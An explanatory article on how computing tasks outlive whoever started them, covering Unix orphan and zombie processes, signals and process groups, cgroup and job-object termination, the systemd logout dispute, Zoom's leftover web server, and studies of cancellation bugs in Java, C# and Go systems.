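# Orphaned processes, forgotten cloud resources and runaway automation: how delegated work outlives its creators in ordinary computing

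## What does it mean for a task to outlive whoever started it?

In computing, a task outlives whoever started it when it keeps running after the program that launched it has exited, or after the person who launched it has left or lost interest. The task may be one helper program on a laptop or a group of rented machines in a data centre. Operating systems allow this, and a lot of ordinary software depends on it. It becomes a problem when the task costs money or does damage and nobody wants the result, and a worse one when somebody has tried to stop it and failed.

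The web browser Microsoft Edge has a background mode. Microsoft tells system administrators that on Windows, this mode means Edge processes can start when the user signs in and "keep running after the last browser window is closed". The browsing session also stays active, along with its session cookies, the pieces of data that websites use to recognise a logged-in visitor. The mode is off until someone turns it on, and an icon near the clock shows that the browser is running and lets the user close it. The browser is working as intended, but a user who closes the last window may think it has stopped. Much of the trouble with surviving tasks starts from this kind of gap between what an action does and what the user thinks it does.

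### Processes, principals and stop commands

A program is a set of instructions, and a process is a running instance of a program, with its own memory and an identifying number. One program can run as several processes at once. When a process starts another, the first is the parent and the second is the child, which can have children of its own. The Open Group, which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like operating systems, defines a process's parent as the process that "created (or inherited)" it. "Inherited" covers the case where the creator ends first and a system process takes its place as parent.

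A child process does not automatically end when its creator does. *_Exit(3p)*, a manual page that reprints the POSIX rules for ending a process, states that termination "does not directly terminate its children", though it adds that some children end indirectly. According to Microsoft's *Terminating a Process*, Windows also does not end a process's children when it ends the process.

The operating system records each process's parent, but that record does not establish whom the work is for. The principal is the person, organisation or program on whose behalf a task runs and who has the right to stop it. Delegation means handing work to someone or something else, and it easily forms chains. For example, a person starts a program, the program starts helpers, and a helper sends part of the job to another machine. An AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take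 actions and start other programs) can add more links. Often no single record covers the whole chain.

Whether a process still has its parent is a poor guide to whether its principal still wants the work. Suppose an accountant sets a scheduler to produce a weekly report and then leaves the firm. The scheduler, which is the parent of each report process, keeps running normally, so the operating system shows nothing wrong, but nobody reads the report. Now suppose a researcher starts a long calculation, sets it to keep running after the login session ends, and goes home. The calculation has lost its parent, but the researcher still wants it to finish. A list of processes that have lost their original parents would therefore miss the unwanted report and include the wanted calculation.

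A stop command is any instruction meant to end a task, such as a signal from the operating system, a cancel request inside a program, the deletion of a rented machine, or a kill switch. Some stop commands work without the task's help, but under cooperative cancellation the task must notice the request and end itself. *Cancellation in Systems* (Sethi, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a study of how 13 widely used software systems cancel tasks, describes the built-in mechanisms of Java, C# and Go as essentially a flag. Whoever requests the cancellation sets the flag, and the task can check it and then choose how and when to end.

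A task may not respond to a request to stop. Forced termination does not need the task's cooperation, because an outside authority such as the operating system ends it. But the task may stop partway through its work, leaving a file half written or a shared resource locked. Sethi and colleagues regard forced stopping of tasks inside a program as error-prone, and point out that Java now discourages its own method for doing it.

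### Orphans and zombies

An orphan process is one that is still running after the process that started it has ended. It can compute, write files and send messages over the network as it did before.

A zombie process, in Unix, is close to the reverse, because it has ended but its parent has not yet collected the record of how it ended. The Open Group defines it as the "remains of a live process". The Linux manual page *wait(2)* lists what the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps in that record: the process's number, its termination status and its resource usage. The kernel discards the record once the parent collects it. A zombie does no work, and a stop command has no effect on it because it has already ended. Zombies do harm mainly when they accumulate, since each takes up a slot in the kernel's table of processes, and if the table fills, the machine cannot start any new ones.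 If the parent ends without collecting the record, a system process adopts the zombie and removes it.

The Open Group's standard uses "process" for both live processes and zombies, and defines a process's lifetime as ending when its process ID is returned to the system. A simple count of processes on a Unix machine can therefore be misleading, because it may include some that stopped working long ago.

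The word "zombie" has other meanings outside operating systems. People who run data centres use it for a server that is switched on but does nothing useful, also known as a comatose server. Security writers use it for a computer that an intruder controls remotely. Both kinds of machine are on and can act, but a Unix zombie is only the record of a process that has ended, so the Unix meaning will mislead someone reading a data-centre survey.

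### Survival on purpose

Much work outlives whoever started it because somebody wants it to. A web server has to answer visitors long after the engineer who started it has logged out, and a nightly backup is most useful when nobody needs to be there. Sethi and colleagues separate tasks with a clear end, such as handling one user's request, from tasks with an "open end", which stop only when the system shuts down or someone explicitly asks them to. Their example is a task that keeps data in memory for other tasks to use, which would be worthless if it ended with whoever started it.

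Software can also stop too many tasks. In some of the bugs that Sethi and colleagues collected, one task finished and the software then cancelled related tasks whose results were still needed. A rule that every task must end with its creator would cause more of these failures. A task is therefore not faulty just because it outlives its creator. To judge whether it is, an observer has to know whether anyone still wants the work and whether anyone has tried to end it, and the operating system records neither.

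### Five points at which stopping can fail

The owner of an online shop might rent a server to run a program that copies competitors' prices every night. An attempt to get rid of that program could fail at five points.

1. No one sends a stop. The owner gives up the shop and forgets the server, and the program goes on copying prices for a business that no longer exists.
2. The stop does not reach the task. The owner presses "stop" in a control panel, which ends the main program. The main program had started two helpers on another server, and the panel has no record of them.
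3. The stop arrives, but the task ignores it or notices it late. The program checks for stop requests only between one competitor's website and the next, and tonight it is waiting for a site that never answers.
4. The task ends but starts again, or a copy of it carries on. A second program restarts the first whenever it finds it missing. The owner installed it to deal with crashes, and it has no way to tell a crash from a deliberate stop.
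5. The task ends but leaves behind permissions or references that others still act on. The price program is gone. Its last price file is still there, and the shop's checkout software sets prices from it for weeks.

The first three points follow the order of events in any cancellation. Sethi and colleagues divide cancellation in nearly the same way, into initiating a cancel, propagating it to the target and fulfilling it, and they found bugs in every phase. Their "defective cleanup" category, where a cancelled task leaves shared data or resources in a bad state, is close to the fifth point. They don't list a task that ends properly and then starts again as a separate cause.

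The two schemes also treat dependent tasks differently. When someone cancels a task and the tasks that depend on it keep running, Sethi and colleagues classify the bug as an initiation bug, because no code sent those dependent tasks a cancel. From the principal's side, this is a failure at the second point, because the principal sent a stop meant for the whole job and it didn't reach part of it. Their figures for initiation bugs therefore include both cases where nobody tried to stop anything and cases where somebody did.

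One of their examples is a borderline case. In Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data across many machines, resource-intensive jobs kept running after the user's session had closed. Spark could cancel jobs, but closing a session did not trigger cancellation. Whether the user gave a stop command depends on why the session closed. Someone who closed it to end the jobs did, but someone whose laptop ran out of battery did not. The system's logs might look the same in both cases.

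The intention is much clearer when a user uninstalls a program. The Register's *Wondering how to whack Zoom's dodgy hidden web server on your Mac?* (2019) reported that Zoom's video-conferencing app had placed a hidden web server on users' Macs. The server let people join a meeting without first answering a Safari prompt. Uninstalling Zoom did not remove the server, and the server would reinstall the app. This illustrates the second point, because the removal missed a component, and the fourth, because that component could bring back the app the user had removed.

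Zoom's first fix had a similar flaw. On 9 July 2019 the company released an app update that removed the server, but it didn't help people who had already deleted the app. They needed a fix from outside the app, which came the next day when Apple set the antivirus engine built into macOS to remove the server wherever it found it, with no action from the user.

### Abandoned tasks and escaped tasks

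A task is abandoned if it still runs although no one needs it and no one has tried to stop it. A task has escaped if it keeps running, or starts again, after its principal has sent a stop command meant to cover it. The shop owner's forgotten server is abandoned, however long it runs and whatever it costs. Zoom's web server escaped when it kept running on a Mac after the owner had uninstalled Zoom. Edge in background mode is neither abandoned nor escaped if its user turned the mode on and wants it.

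Failure at the first point leaves abandoned tasks, provided that nobody needs the work. Failure at the second, third or fourth produces escaped tasks. Failure at the fifth produces neither, strictly speaking, because the task has ended and other software is acting on what it left behind. This distinction matters when counting surviving tasks, even if it doesn't matter to a customer who pays the wrong price.

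The distinction matters most when measuring these tasks. Suppose a company finds that 300 of its 1,000 rented machines do nothing that anyone needs. It sends a delete command to all 300. Of these, 297 are gone for good, but three come back because an automatic rule replaces any machine that disappears. The abandoned share was 300 of the 1,000 machines running, or 30%, while the escape rate is 3 of the 300 machines the company tried to stop, or 1%. Before the clean-up, the company knew the abandoned share, but as far as it knew, the escape rate could have been anything from zero to 100%.

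A count of abandoned tasks does not set an upper or lower limit on the escape rate. It may be a weak hint, because a company that has lost track of a third of its machines will probably also send stop commands that miss a few. But that is a guess about how organisations behave, and it would need its own evidence.

The two figures also depend on timing in different ways. A survey taken at a single moment is more likely to catch tasks that last longer. A machine that everyone forgot for a year turns up in all twelve monthly counts, while a process that ran for ten seconds after its stop command will probably turn up in none. An escape rate means very little unless it gives the time between the stop command and the check. The price program that was waiting for an unresponsive website might count as escaped after ten seconds but as stopped after an hour, if the connection broke in between. A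 task that restarts automatically could count as stopped after ten seconds but be running again after an hour.

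## Why does killing a program leave its child processes running?

On Unix, a kill command usually reaches only the process whose ID the user gave. The kernel does not pass the signal on to that process's children, so they keep running after it ends. For the children to end too, either the parent has to stop them before it exits, or someone has to send the signal to a group that contains them all.

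### How a child starts, and what happens when its parent ends

To start another program, a Unix program first calls `fork`, which makes a near copy of the calling process with a new process number. The copy then calls `exec`, which replaces the program it is running but keeps the number. When someone types `sleep 1000` at a shell (the program that reads typed commands and runs them), the shell forks and the copy becomes `sleep`, which exits after 1,000 seconds.

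After the fork, the two processes are separate. The child has copies of its parent's user identity and signal-handling settings, but later changes in the parent do not affect it. The parent can call `wait`, which pauses it until a child ends and then collects the child's record. The kernel also signals the parent when a child ends, but by default it does not signal the child when the parent ends.

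The system process that adopts orphans has historically been `init`, process number 1. Under the POSIX rules in *_Exit(3p)*, this adoption happens the same way whether the parent finished normally, crashed or was killed. The kernel also overwrites the parent's number in each child's record, so an administrator who lists the processes afterwards can't tell from that field which program started them.

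On Linux, an orphan's new parent can be a process other than process 1. Since version 3.4 of the kernel, a process can declare itself a "subreaper", and the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024) explain that an orphan then goes to its nearest living ancestor of this kind. The Linux kernel's *prctl* patch introduced this feature for service managers, the programs that start and supervise background services. Many services detached themselves on starting and ended up under process 1, so their manager was no longer notified when they ended. A subreaper is notified, and may then restart the process. Adoption by a subreaper makes an orphan easier to track but does not end it.

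### Why a signal stops at one process

A signal is a short numbered notice that the kernel delivers to a process, and the `kill` command sends one. According to the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*, a positive number selects the process with that ID, a number below −1 selects a process group, and another form selects every process that the sender has permission to signal. No form selects a process and everything it started.

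The `kill` command sends SIGTERM unless the user specifies another signal. SIGTERM ends a process by default, but the process can ignore it, or catch it and run its own code first, which makes this cooperative cancellation. SIGKILL, which users often send as `kill -9`, is forced termination. The Linux manual page *signal(7)* states that a process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL.

A well-written program with helpers catches SIGTERM, stops the helpers, waits for them to end and then exits. It can't do this after SIGKILL, because none of its code runs once the signal takes effect. People commonly try `kill` first and turn to `kill -9` when nothing happens. That ends the parent, but it can orphan helpers that the parent would have stopped if given a few more seconds.

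A program that catches SIGTERM may still respond late. A script for Bash, a widely used shell, can set a "trap", which is code to run when a signal arrives. GNU's *3.7.6 Signals*, part of the Bash manual, explains that if Bash is waiting for a command to complete, it runs the trap only afterwards. A script that has a clean-up trap for SIGTERM and is running `sleep 1000` may therefore take more than 16 minutes to react. If the script instead starts `sleep` in the background and then uses Bash's built-in `wait` command, the trap runs at once. An interactive Bash, the kind that shows a prompt, ignores SIGTERM unless someone has set a trap for it.

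A successful return from `kill` is weak evidence that anything has stopped. It means that the kernel has sent the signal, but the process may catch or ignore it. For a process group, it means only that at least one member got the signal, so the call can succeed even if the sender lacks permission to signal a helper that has switched to another user's account. Checking afterwards whether a process number exists can make a dead process seem to be running, since a zombie keeps its number.

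### Process groups, sessions and the hang-up signal

Unix can signal several processes at once. A process group is a set of processes with the same group number, and a session is a set of groups, typically everything started from one terminal window or login. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, both exist to let shells manage jobs. A child begins in its parent's group and session, but an interactive shell puts each new command, or chain of connected commands, in its own group.

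When a user presses Ctrl-C, the kernel sends an interrupt signal to every process in the foreground group, the group currently using the terminal. Ctrl-C can therefore reliably end a program and all its helpers. If the user runs the same program in the background and stops it with `kill`, the helpers may keep running because the signal went to only one process.

The hang-up signal, SIGHUP, dates from when a user's terminal could lose its telephone line. If the terminal disappears, for instance when the user closes its window, the kernel normally sends SIGHUP to the session leader, the process that created the session. This is usually the shell, and Bash passes SIGHUP on to all its jobs before it exits. When a session leader ends, the kernel also sends SIGHUP to the foreground process group, according to the Linux man page *setsid(2)*.

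When the user types `exit` instead of closing the window, Bash ends normally and sends no SIGHUP to jobs still running in the background, unless the user has turned on the `huponexit` option, which applies to login shells. A background calculation that would die if the window were closed can therefore survive `exit`. The reason is historical. Unix used signals for exceptional events, such as a lost connection, and typing `exit` was an ordinary way to finish.

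If a process ends and leaves an orphaned process group with a suspended member, no shell remains to resume that member, and it would stay suspended forever. POSIX therefore requires the kernel to send the group SIGHUP, then SIGCONT, which resumes suspended processes. Members that neither catch nor ignore SIGHUP then end.

The hang-up signal is the traditional Unix mechanism that comes closest to a rule that work ends with whoever started it. But it depends on a terminal, so a command that a build server or coding agent starts without one may never get the signal.

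### Detaching a process on purpose

Several tools let a job survive a hang-up. The `nohup` command tells the kernel to ignore SIGHUP, then calls `exec` to become the requested command. This works because an ignored signal stays ignored across `exec`, whereas a caught signal goes back to its default. Bash's `disown` removes the job from the list of jobs to which the shell will send SIGHUP, so it can be used after the job has started.

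The system call `setsid` goes further. It puts the calling process in a new session and a new group, with no terminal. Background services traditionally combine it with two forks:

1. The program forks and the original process exits. The child now does not lead any process group, and `setsid` requires this.
2. The child calls `setsid` and becomes the leader of a new session.
3. The child forks again and exits. The grandchild is in the new session but does not lead it, so it will not gain a controlling terminal by accident if it opens one.

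When the child ends, process 1 or a subreaper adopts the grandchild. A SIGKILL sent to the grandchild's process ID will still end it, but that ID can be hard to find because the program that started the chain had only the ID of its immediate child. Many services therefore write their own process ID to a file.

### One script and three ways to kill it

Suppose a user at an interactive shell, process 4000, runs a Bash script with three lines:

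```
sleep 1000 &
setsid sleep 2000 &
wait
```

The `&` starts a command in the background, and `setsid` here is a small command that calls the system call of the same name before running `sleep`. The interactive shell gives the script its own group. A shell running a script normally does not manage jobs, so it leaves its children in its own group unless they move themselves. The process table then contains these entries:

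| Process | Number | Parent | Group | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell running the script | 4100 | 4000 | 4100 | 4000 |
| `sleep 1000` | 4101 | 4100 | 4100 | 4000 |
| `sleep 2000` | 4102 | 4100 | 4102 | 4102 |

The next table compares three ways the user can stop the script, each starting from the state above. All three use SIGKILL, and no subreaper is present. The third uses a control group, or cgroup, a Linux mechanism for managing a set of processes together. An administrator had put the script's shell in a new cgroup before the shell started its children.

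| Process | After `kill -9 4100` | After `kill -9 -- -4100` | After killing the cgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 4100 | ended | ended | ended |
| `sleep 1000`, 4101 | running, parent now 1 | ended | ended |
| `sleep 2000`, 4102 | running, parent now 1 | running, parent now 1 | ended |

Only the cgroup still includes the child that made its own session. The Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2* explains that a new process starts in the cgroup its parent belongs to at that moment. Calling `setsid` changes the child's session and process group but not its cgroup. If the administrator had moved the shell after it started the two `sleep` commands, the commands would have stayed in the old cgroup, because moving a process does not move its existing children.

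The middle column depends on the commands being in a script. If the user had typed `sleep 1000 &` at the prompt, the interactive shell would have put it in a separate group, and a signal to the shell's group would have missed it. A user who has made the first mistake, killing only process 4100, can still partly recover by signalling group 4100. This works even after the shell has exited, because the group exists as long as `sleep 1000` is in it.

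If the user meant to end the whole job, two tasks escaped in the first case and one in the second.

### Forced termination of a whole tree

Linux developers built cgroups mainly to share out processor time and memory, but cgroups are also useful for stopping processes because a child cannot leave its group just by changing session. systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, gives each service its own cgroup. To kill a service, systemd used to read the list of processes in the cgroup, signal each one, and then check the list again in case a process had forked since the last reading.

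In May 2021 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed a file called `cgroup.kill` that has the kernel kill a whole cgroup. Writing "1" to the file sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup and in any cgroups below it. Brauner (2021), in *[PATCH v3 1/5] cgroup* explained that the kernel marks the cgroup before it starts killing. Whenever a fork finishes, the kernel checks for the mark and, if it is there, kills the new child immediately. This method doesn't depend on a list of processes, so a program can't escape it by continuing to fork.

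Developers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *A "kill" button for control groups*, a reader discussion on the Linux news site LWN, zblaxell (2021) pointed out that a process with the right permissions could move between cgroups and escape a simple killing program. Another reader replied that systemd would kill processes faster than they could move, so the problem was theoretical. Lennart Poettering, systemd's lead developer, said in the same discussion that the patch fixed a real problem. systemd could have frozen the whole cgroup before killing it, but he objected that freezing can be slow when processes are waiting on the kernel, and that a tool for getting rid of broken programs has to be quick. None of them gave figures for how often a process had escaped.

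Using the file does not kill kernel threads, or a process that had permission to move elsewhere and had already done so. A process stuck inside the kernel, waiting for a failed disk or network drive, may also remain until the wait ends, even with a SIGKILL pending.

Xie (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation/cgroup-v2*, proposed a warning that anyone with write access to the file can kill every process in the cgroup, including those they could not normally signal. This power avoids the permission gap in group signals, but an administrator should be careful about giving anyone else write access.

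Containers, which package a program so that it runs apart from the rest of the machine, often add a process-number namespace, in which processes are numbered separately, starting from 1. When process 1 in the namespace ends, the kernel sends SIGKILL to all the others, even those that have started their own sessions. Killing that one process from outside therefore usually kills the whole container. Brauner lists as exceptions containers that share the host's numbering and containers with helpers that belong to the same cgroup but sit outside the namespace. `cgroup.kill` kills these helpers too, because it ignores namespaces.

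SIGTERM, the signal normally used to stop a program, may have no effect in a container. To prevent accidental shutdowns, Linux delivers a signal to process 1 only if that process has set up a handler for it, and the same rule applies to process 1 in a namespace. An ordinary program running as process 1 may not have a handler for SIGTERM, so the signal does nothing, even though it would end the same program on a normal machine. By default, Docker waits ten seconds after sending SIGTERM and then sends SIGKILL, which does work from outside the namespace.

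On Windows, the equivalent is a job object, which holds a set of processes. A program can create a job, set it to "kill on close" and put a child process in it. The child's own children join the job by default. The program holds a handle, which is a reference to the job, and when the last handle closes, Windows ends every process in the job. Windows closes a program's handles however the program ends, so the children end even if somebody kills the parent by force. Unlike `cgroup.kill`, which somebody has to write to, this happens automatically, so it can end work that would otherwise be abandoned as well as work that somebody is trying to stop.

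This method can also leave processes running. If a child inherits a copy of the handle, the job stays open after the parent exits, or the job may allow its processes to start others outside it.

All of these mechanisms track processes by what created them. If a script sends a request to a service that was already running, the service creates any new process needed for the work, and that process belongs to the service's cgroup. For example, Docker's usual command-line tool has a background service create the container, so killing the script's cgroup ends the tool but leaves the container running.

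### The dispute over logging out

systemd also puts each login session in its own cgroup, so it can find everything that a user started there, including processes that have detached themselves. In May 2016, version 230 changed a default setting called `KillUserProcesses` from "no" to "yes". From then on, unless a Linux distribution or an administrator chose otherwise, logging out ended every process left in the session.

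`nohup` no longer gave reliable protection, because systemd would send SIGKILL to processes that survived SIGHUP. `setsid` and the double fork did not help either, since they don't change a process's cgroup. The change also affected `screen` and `tmux`, which people mainly use to keep a terminal session alive on a remote machine so they can log out and reconnect later.

systemd's developers argued that sessions should clean up after themselves. Desktop programs often failed to exit at logout, and their remains used resources and could interfere with the next login. Poettering also saw a security problem in letting a user's code run without restriction after the user had left, and thought that this should need an administrator's permission. Users who wanted a job to survive could start it through systemd, outside the login session, and an administrator could switch on "lingering" for them,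 which keeps their services running after they have logged out of every session.

Opponents replied that people who used `nohup`, `screen` or `tmux` had already shown that they wanted their processes to keep running after logout, and that these methods had worked for decades. They said the new default could destroy hours of computation without warning, and users would find out only when they logged back in. They also objected that programs that run on many kinds of Unix would need systemd-specific code to do something they could already do. Some thought developers should instead fix the desktop programs that failed to exit.

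The two sides disagree about whether logging out should stop a user's processes, and which ones. The old default left processes running, so forgotten programs could pile up, while the new one ended everything in the session, which could kill jobs people still wanted. The opponents had the better case on `nohup` and `tmux`, since using either is a fairly clear sign that the user wants the job to continue. For a stray desktop helper that nobody knows is running, the developers are more likely to be right that logging out means it should stop.

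Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, soon restored the old behaviour in its packages, while systemd's developers kept the new default. Two Linux machines running the same version of systemd could therefore treat the same leftover process differently, with one killing it and the other leaving it running.

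## How do cancel requests fail inside larger software systems?

A database or web server may be handling thousands of requests in one process, so killing the process to cancel one request would stop all the others. Many such programs run their requests on threads, which are separate lines of execution that share the process's memory. The program therefore needs its own way to stop one piece of work, such as a slow query that a user has given up on, without interrupting the rest.

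### Why languages gave up forced stopping

Java used to let one thread forcibly stop another with a method called `Thread.stop`. A thread that has to change several pieces of shared data together first takes a lock, which keeps other threads away until the change is complete. According to *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, `Thread.stop` made the stopped thread release all its locks. If a thread was stopped after taking £100 out of one account but before adding it to another, other threads could read the half-changed accounts and act on them. The user got no warning, so the £100 could stay missing for a long time before anyone noticed.

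Java's developers deprecated the method in 1998, advising programmers not to use it. They removed it in version 26, according to OpenJDK's *Release Note*. Microsoft gives a similar reason for disabling `Thread.Abort` in current versions of .NET, the platform on which C# programs run. A programmer who aborts another thread can't know what code that thread has already run, or whether it has released the resources it was holding.

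Killing a whole process carries less of this risk, because the half-changed memory disappears with it. But files and databases outlast the process. *Mitigating Application Resource Overload with Targeted Task Cancellation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a database backup killed partway through, which could leave only some tables backed up.

### How Java, C# and Go pass on a cancel request

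All three languages now use a flag for cooperative cancellation, but they differ in where the program keeps the flag and whether other code can clear it.

In Java, each thread has a single interrupt flag, which another thread sets by calling `interrupt()`. The task can check the flag at any time. If the thread is waiting in a call such as `sleep`, that call ends early, clears the flag and throws an `InterruptedException`, an error report that passes up from function to function until some code handles it. The code that catches the exception must stop the task, pass the exception on or set the flag again, or the request is lost.

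In C#, the requester creates a cancellation token and passes it to the task, usually as a function argument. Any code with the token can check whether someone has cancelled it, and no code can undo the cancellation. Go's `Context` works much the same way, and cancelling one context also cancels any contexts derived from it. A program can use several tokens for different purposes, such as one for the user's cancel button and another for a time limit, but a function can only check the tokens it receives.

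Many Java programs also use their own cancel flags, which are ordinary variables that several threads can read. Setting one does not wake a thread that is waiting for something else.

### What went wrong in 13 systems

Sethi and colleagues studied eight open-source systems written in Java, including the database Cassandra and the data-processing system Spark, as well as three in Go and two in C#. They chose the Java systems mainly for their popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the Go systems because they did similar jobs. They chose the C# systems because they were the two among the 50 most popular C# projects that used cancellation extensively.

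They then searched each project's issue tracker, where users and developers report problems, for the words "abort", "cancel", "interrupt" and "terminate". They kept valid reports that developers had resolved by June 2021, and dropped any that were unclear or had nothing to do with cancelling tasks. This left 156 bugs, of which 110 were in Java systems, 26 in Go and 20 in C#. They assigned each bug to one main cause:

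| Phase | What went wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the cancel | No cancel sent when one was due | 34 |
| Starting the cancel | Faulty check of whether a cancel was due | 7 |
| Starting the cancel | Unnecessary cancel | 8 |
| Passing it on | Request late or badly timed | 22 |
| Passing it on | Request dropped | 24 |
| Carrying it out | Task did not check for the request | 12 |
| Carrying it out | Task noticed the request but did not act on it | 6 |
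| Carrying it out | Defective cleanup | 34 |
| Other | Miscellaneous errors | 9 |

When software failed to send a cancel that was due, it was usually because one task had failed or been cancelled and the software didn't cancel a task that depended on it. Spark jobs that kept running after a user's session closed, recorded as SPARK-21738, are another example of a missing cancel. Developers only had to add the missing cancel to fix these bugs, but finding every place that needs one is harder because each system had its own improvised way of tracking dependencies between tasks.

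One of the dropped requests, KAFKA-4375, shows how a cancel can disappear inside code that looks correct. Kafka is a system for passing streams of messages between programs. In simplified form, the bug worked like this:

1. The task's main function, `run`, called a second function, `commitSync`, which called `sleep`.
2. Another thread asked the task to stop, which set its flag.
3. `sleep` ended early, cleared the flag and threw an exception.
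4. `commitSync` caught the exception, but did not pass it on or set the flag again.
5. `run` checked the flag, found it clear and carried on. It skipped the code that would have stopped its child tasks.

A programmer who read only `run` would have found nothing wrong with its code for handling a cancel. Developers fixed bugs like this by passing the exception on. These lost flags account for about 15% of the Java bugs. They can't occur in C# or Go, where no code can clear a cancelled token, but close to 15% of the bugs in those languages came from code that did not pass a token to a function that needed it. In the web framework ASP.NET Core, for example, one function had separate tokens for cancel requests from the user and from the system, but passed only the user's token to a library. A cancel from the system had no effect while the library was working.

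In SPARK-1582, one of the late requests, the task relied on a custom cancel flag. It checked the flag at the start of each round of work and then waited for the next item in a queue. If no item came, it never checked the flag again and could occupy its thread indefinitely. Other bugs in this group depended on bad timing, such as a cancel sent just after the task was submitted or at the same moment as another cancel. Some of those requests were lost altogether rather than delayed.

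The 12 tasks that did not check for a cancel request typically had a long-running loop or function that never read the flag or token. The six that detected a request but did not act on it were all in Java, where code caught the exception and then ignored it. Sethi and colleagues suggest that this may be because the exception does not show the programmer who requested the cancellation or why.

In one defective cleanup, a cancelled task in Cassandra deleted its ordinary result files but not its temporary ones, which could quickly fill the disk. In HBase, another database, a cancelled task left behind a snapshot of data that later tasks might reuse, risking data corruption or loss. Cooperative cancellation lets a task clean up before it ends, but a programmer still has to write the cleanup code correctly. Unnecessary cancels instead stop tasks that should keep running, as in an HBase bug where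 starting a task could cancel others with higher priority.

In 64 of the 156 bugs, or 41%, the software sent a cancel request but the task did not respond to it properly or in time. These bugs, in which the request was late, dropped, unchecked or ignored, can produce escaped tasks. In another 41 bugs, or 26%, the software sent no cancel request to a task that should have received one. This group includes both abandoned and escaped tasks.

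The study also covers 62 requests for new cancel features, all with patches that developers had approved or merged. Thirty were meant to stop work whose results had become useless, including six where a user had disconnected or a time limit had run out. Another 28 were meant to let users cancel work they no longer wanted, and four to stop work so that more important tasks could run. Many of these requests describe the same problem as the missing-cancel bugs. Sethi and colleagues think people tended to report it as a bug when the consequences were worse.

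### Shares of bugs are not failure rates

The table counts each bug once, whether it blocks every cancel request or loses one in a million, so these percentages don't show how likely a cancel request is to fail. Calculating that would require the number of requests the systems received and the number that failed, and bug reports include neither.

Sethi and colleagues believe that people under-report these bugs because cancel code is hard to test. Their search also missed any report that contained none of the chosen keywords. The mix of bugs they found may be skewed too, since people are probably more likely to report a cancel that damages a database than one that lets a job run for an extra ten minutes, but the study has no data on this.

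To look for unreported faults, the researchers wrote checkers, programs that search source code for known mistakes. They ran them on the latest versions of the ten Java and C# systems and examined the matches by hand. About 150 of the roughly 200 genuine matches were the same C# mistake, in which a function received a token but never checked it inside a loop. Most of these were in Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, so the total mainly reflects Roslyn rather than software in general.

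In Java, the checkers also found 14 loops that swallowed an interrupt, 17 calls to a method that clears the interrupt flag where the programmer probably meant to set it, and nine timers that kept running after the task that started them had been cancelled. In C#, they found 18 places where code had a cancellation token and did not pass it on.

Each match is a place where a cancel request could fail, though many of these failures would do little harm in practice. For example, a loop that ignores its cancel token may finish in a few milliseconds anyway. Still, simple searches found known mistakes in nearly all of these systems, even though they were widely used and had many developers.

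### When nobody can tell whether the task has stopped

Ten of the 156 bugs made the software give users wrong information. Hive, Spark and InfluxDB each had a bug that could make them report a running job as cancelled. Another Spark bug did the reverse. A false confirmation is especially bad for a principal because it removes the reason to send a second stop command. Anyone who used a system's own status messages to measure escapes would also count these failed cancellations as successes.

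Developers can fix a false message, but a task on another machine creates a problem that better code cannot entirely remove. Suppose a program sends a cancel request over a network and has had no reply after 30 seconds. Several things could have happened:

| What happened | Is the task still running? |
|---|---|
| The network lost the request | Yes |
| The task ended, but the network lost the reply | No |
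| The other machine crashed before the request arrived | No |
| The other machine is cut off or very slow | Possibly |

A sender that gets no reply to a cancel request can't tell why. Waiting longer helps if a reply eventually arrives, but on an ordinary network no waiting time is long enough to rule out a delay. Sending the request again is usually harmless, because cancelling a task twice normally has the same effect as cancelling it once, but the network can lose the second request too. Even when a reply arrives, the sender knows the task has ended only if the reply confirms it. If the reply confirms only that the request arrived, the task may still keep running.

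The sender then has to act without knowing whether the task has stopped. If it starts a replacement, two copies may run at once and overwrite each other's results. If it waits, it may wait forever for a machine that no longer exists. A lease, which is permission that expires unless someone renews it, avoids some of these problems by making a task stop when it loses contact.

This uncertainty also affects any measured escape rate. If a company sends 1,000 cancel requests, confirms that 980 tasks have ended and finds five still running, the status of the other 15 is unknown. The escape rate is then between 0.5% and 2%, and sending more requests for confirmation will not narrow that range while the machines assigned those 15 tasks are unreachable.

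### How many programs can cancel a request at all?

Hu and colleagues asked this question because they were building Atropos, a tool that relieves an overloaded program by cancelling whichever request is hogging a resource. In one of their tests on the MySQL database, a backup and some long table scans together cut the number of queries handled per second from about 25,000 to 11,000. Removing either the backup or the scans restored the normal speed.

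Hu and colleagues examined the documentation and source code of 151 popular open-source applications to see whether Atropos could use their existing cancel mechanisms. They counted an application as supporting cancellation only if it had a general-purpose way to cancel a task and working code behind it. Of the 151 applications, 115 (76%) did. The share was 82% for C and C++, 74% for Java, 73% for Go and 69% for Python, although the Python group had only 13 applications. Those without cancellation were typically libraries or simple programs that had little need for it.

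The survey shows that a stop command usually exists, but it doesn't measure how often the command works. Hu and colleagues consider these mechanisms generally safe because developers choose where a task may stop. The 34 cleanup bugs that Sethi and colleagues collected are reason to treat that view with some caution, particularly since both projects include Elasticsearch, Solr and etcd.

There is also some indirect evidence that the mechanisms work. Hu and colleagues connected Atropos to six large applications and reproduced 16 real cases of overload. The applications kept 96% of their normal throughput while Atropos cancelled fewer than 0.01% of requests. That result would be hard to get if the cancelled requests had kept their locks. But an average could easily hide an occasional failed cancel, and the researchers had picked cases in which cancelling the right request would help.

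### Stuck threads in production

More recent measurements come from Go programs in everyday use. A Go program can have many thousands of lightweight threads, called goroutines. They often communicate through channels, where a goroutine sending a message may have to wait for another to receive it. If none ever receives it, the sender waits until the program ends, a problem programmers call a goroutine leak.

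In *Dynamic Partial Deadlock Detection and Recovery via Garbage Collection*, Saioc, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks in a real service at the transport company Uber. Over 24 hours, their tool Golf found 252 stuck goroutines across five running copies of the service. These came from only three places in the code, all with the same mistake. In a simplified version, a goroutine sends an email and then tries to report that it has finished, but the code that started it never reads the report.

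A goroutine in this state does no further work, but it has not ended and can tie up a lot of memory. Nobody had tried to stop these 252, so they are closer to abandoned tasks than to escaped ones.

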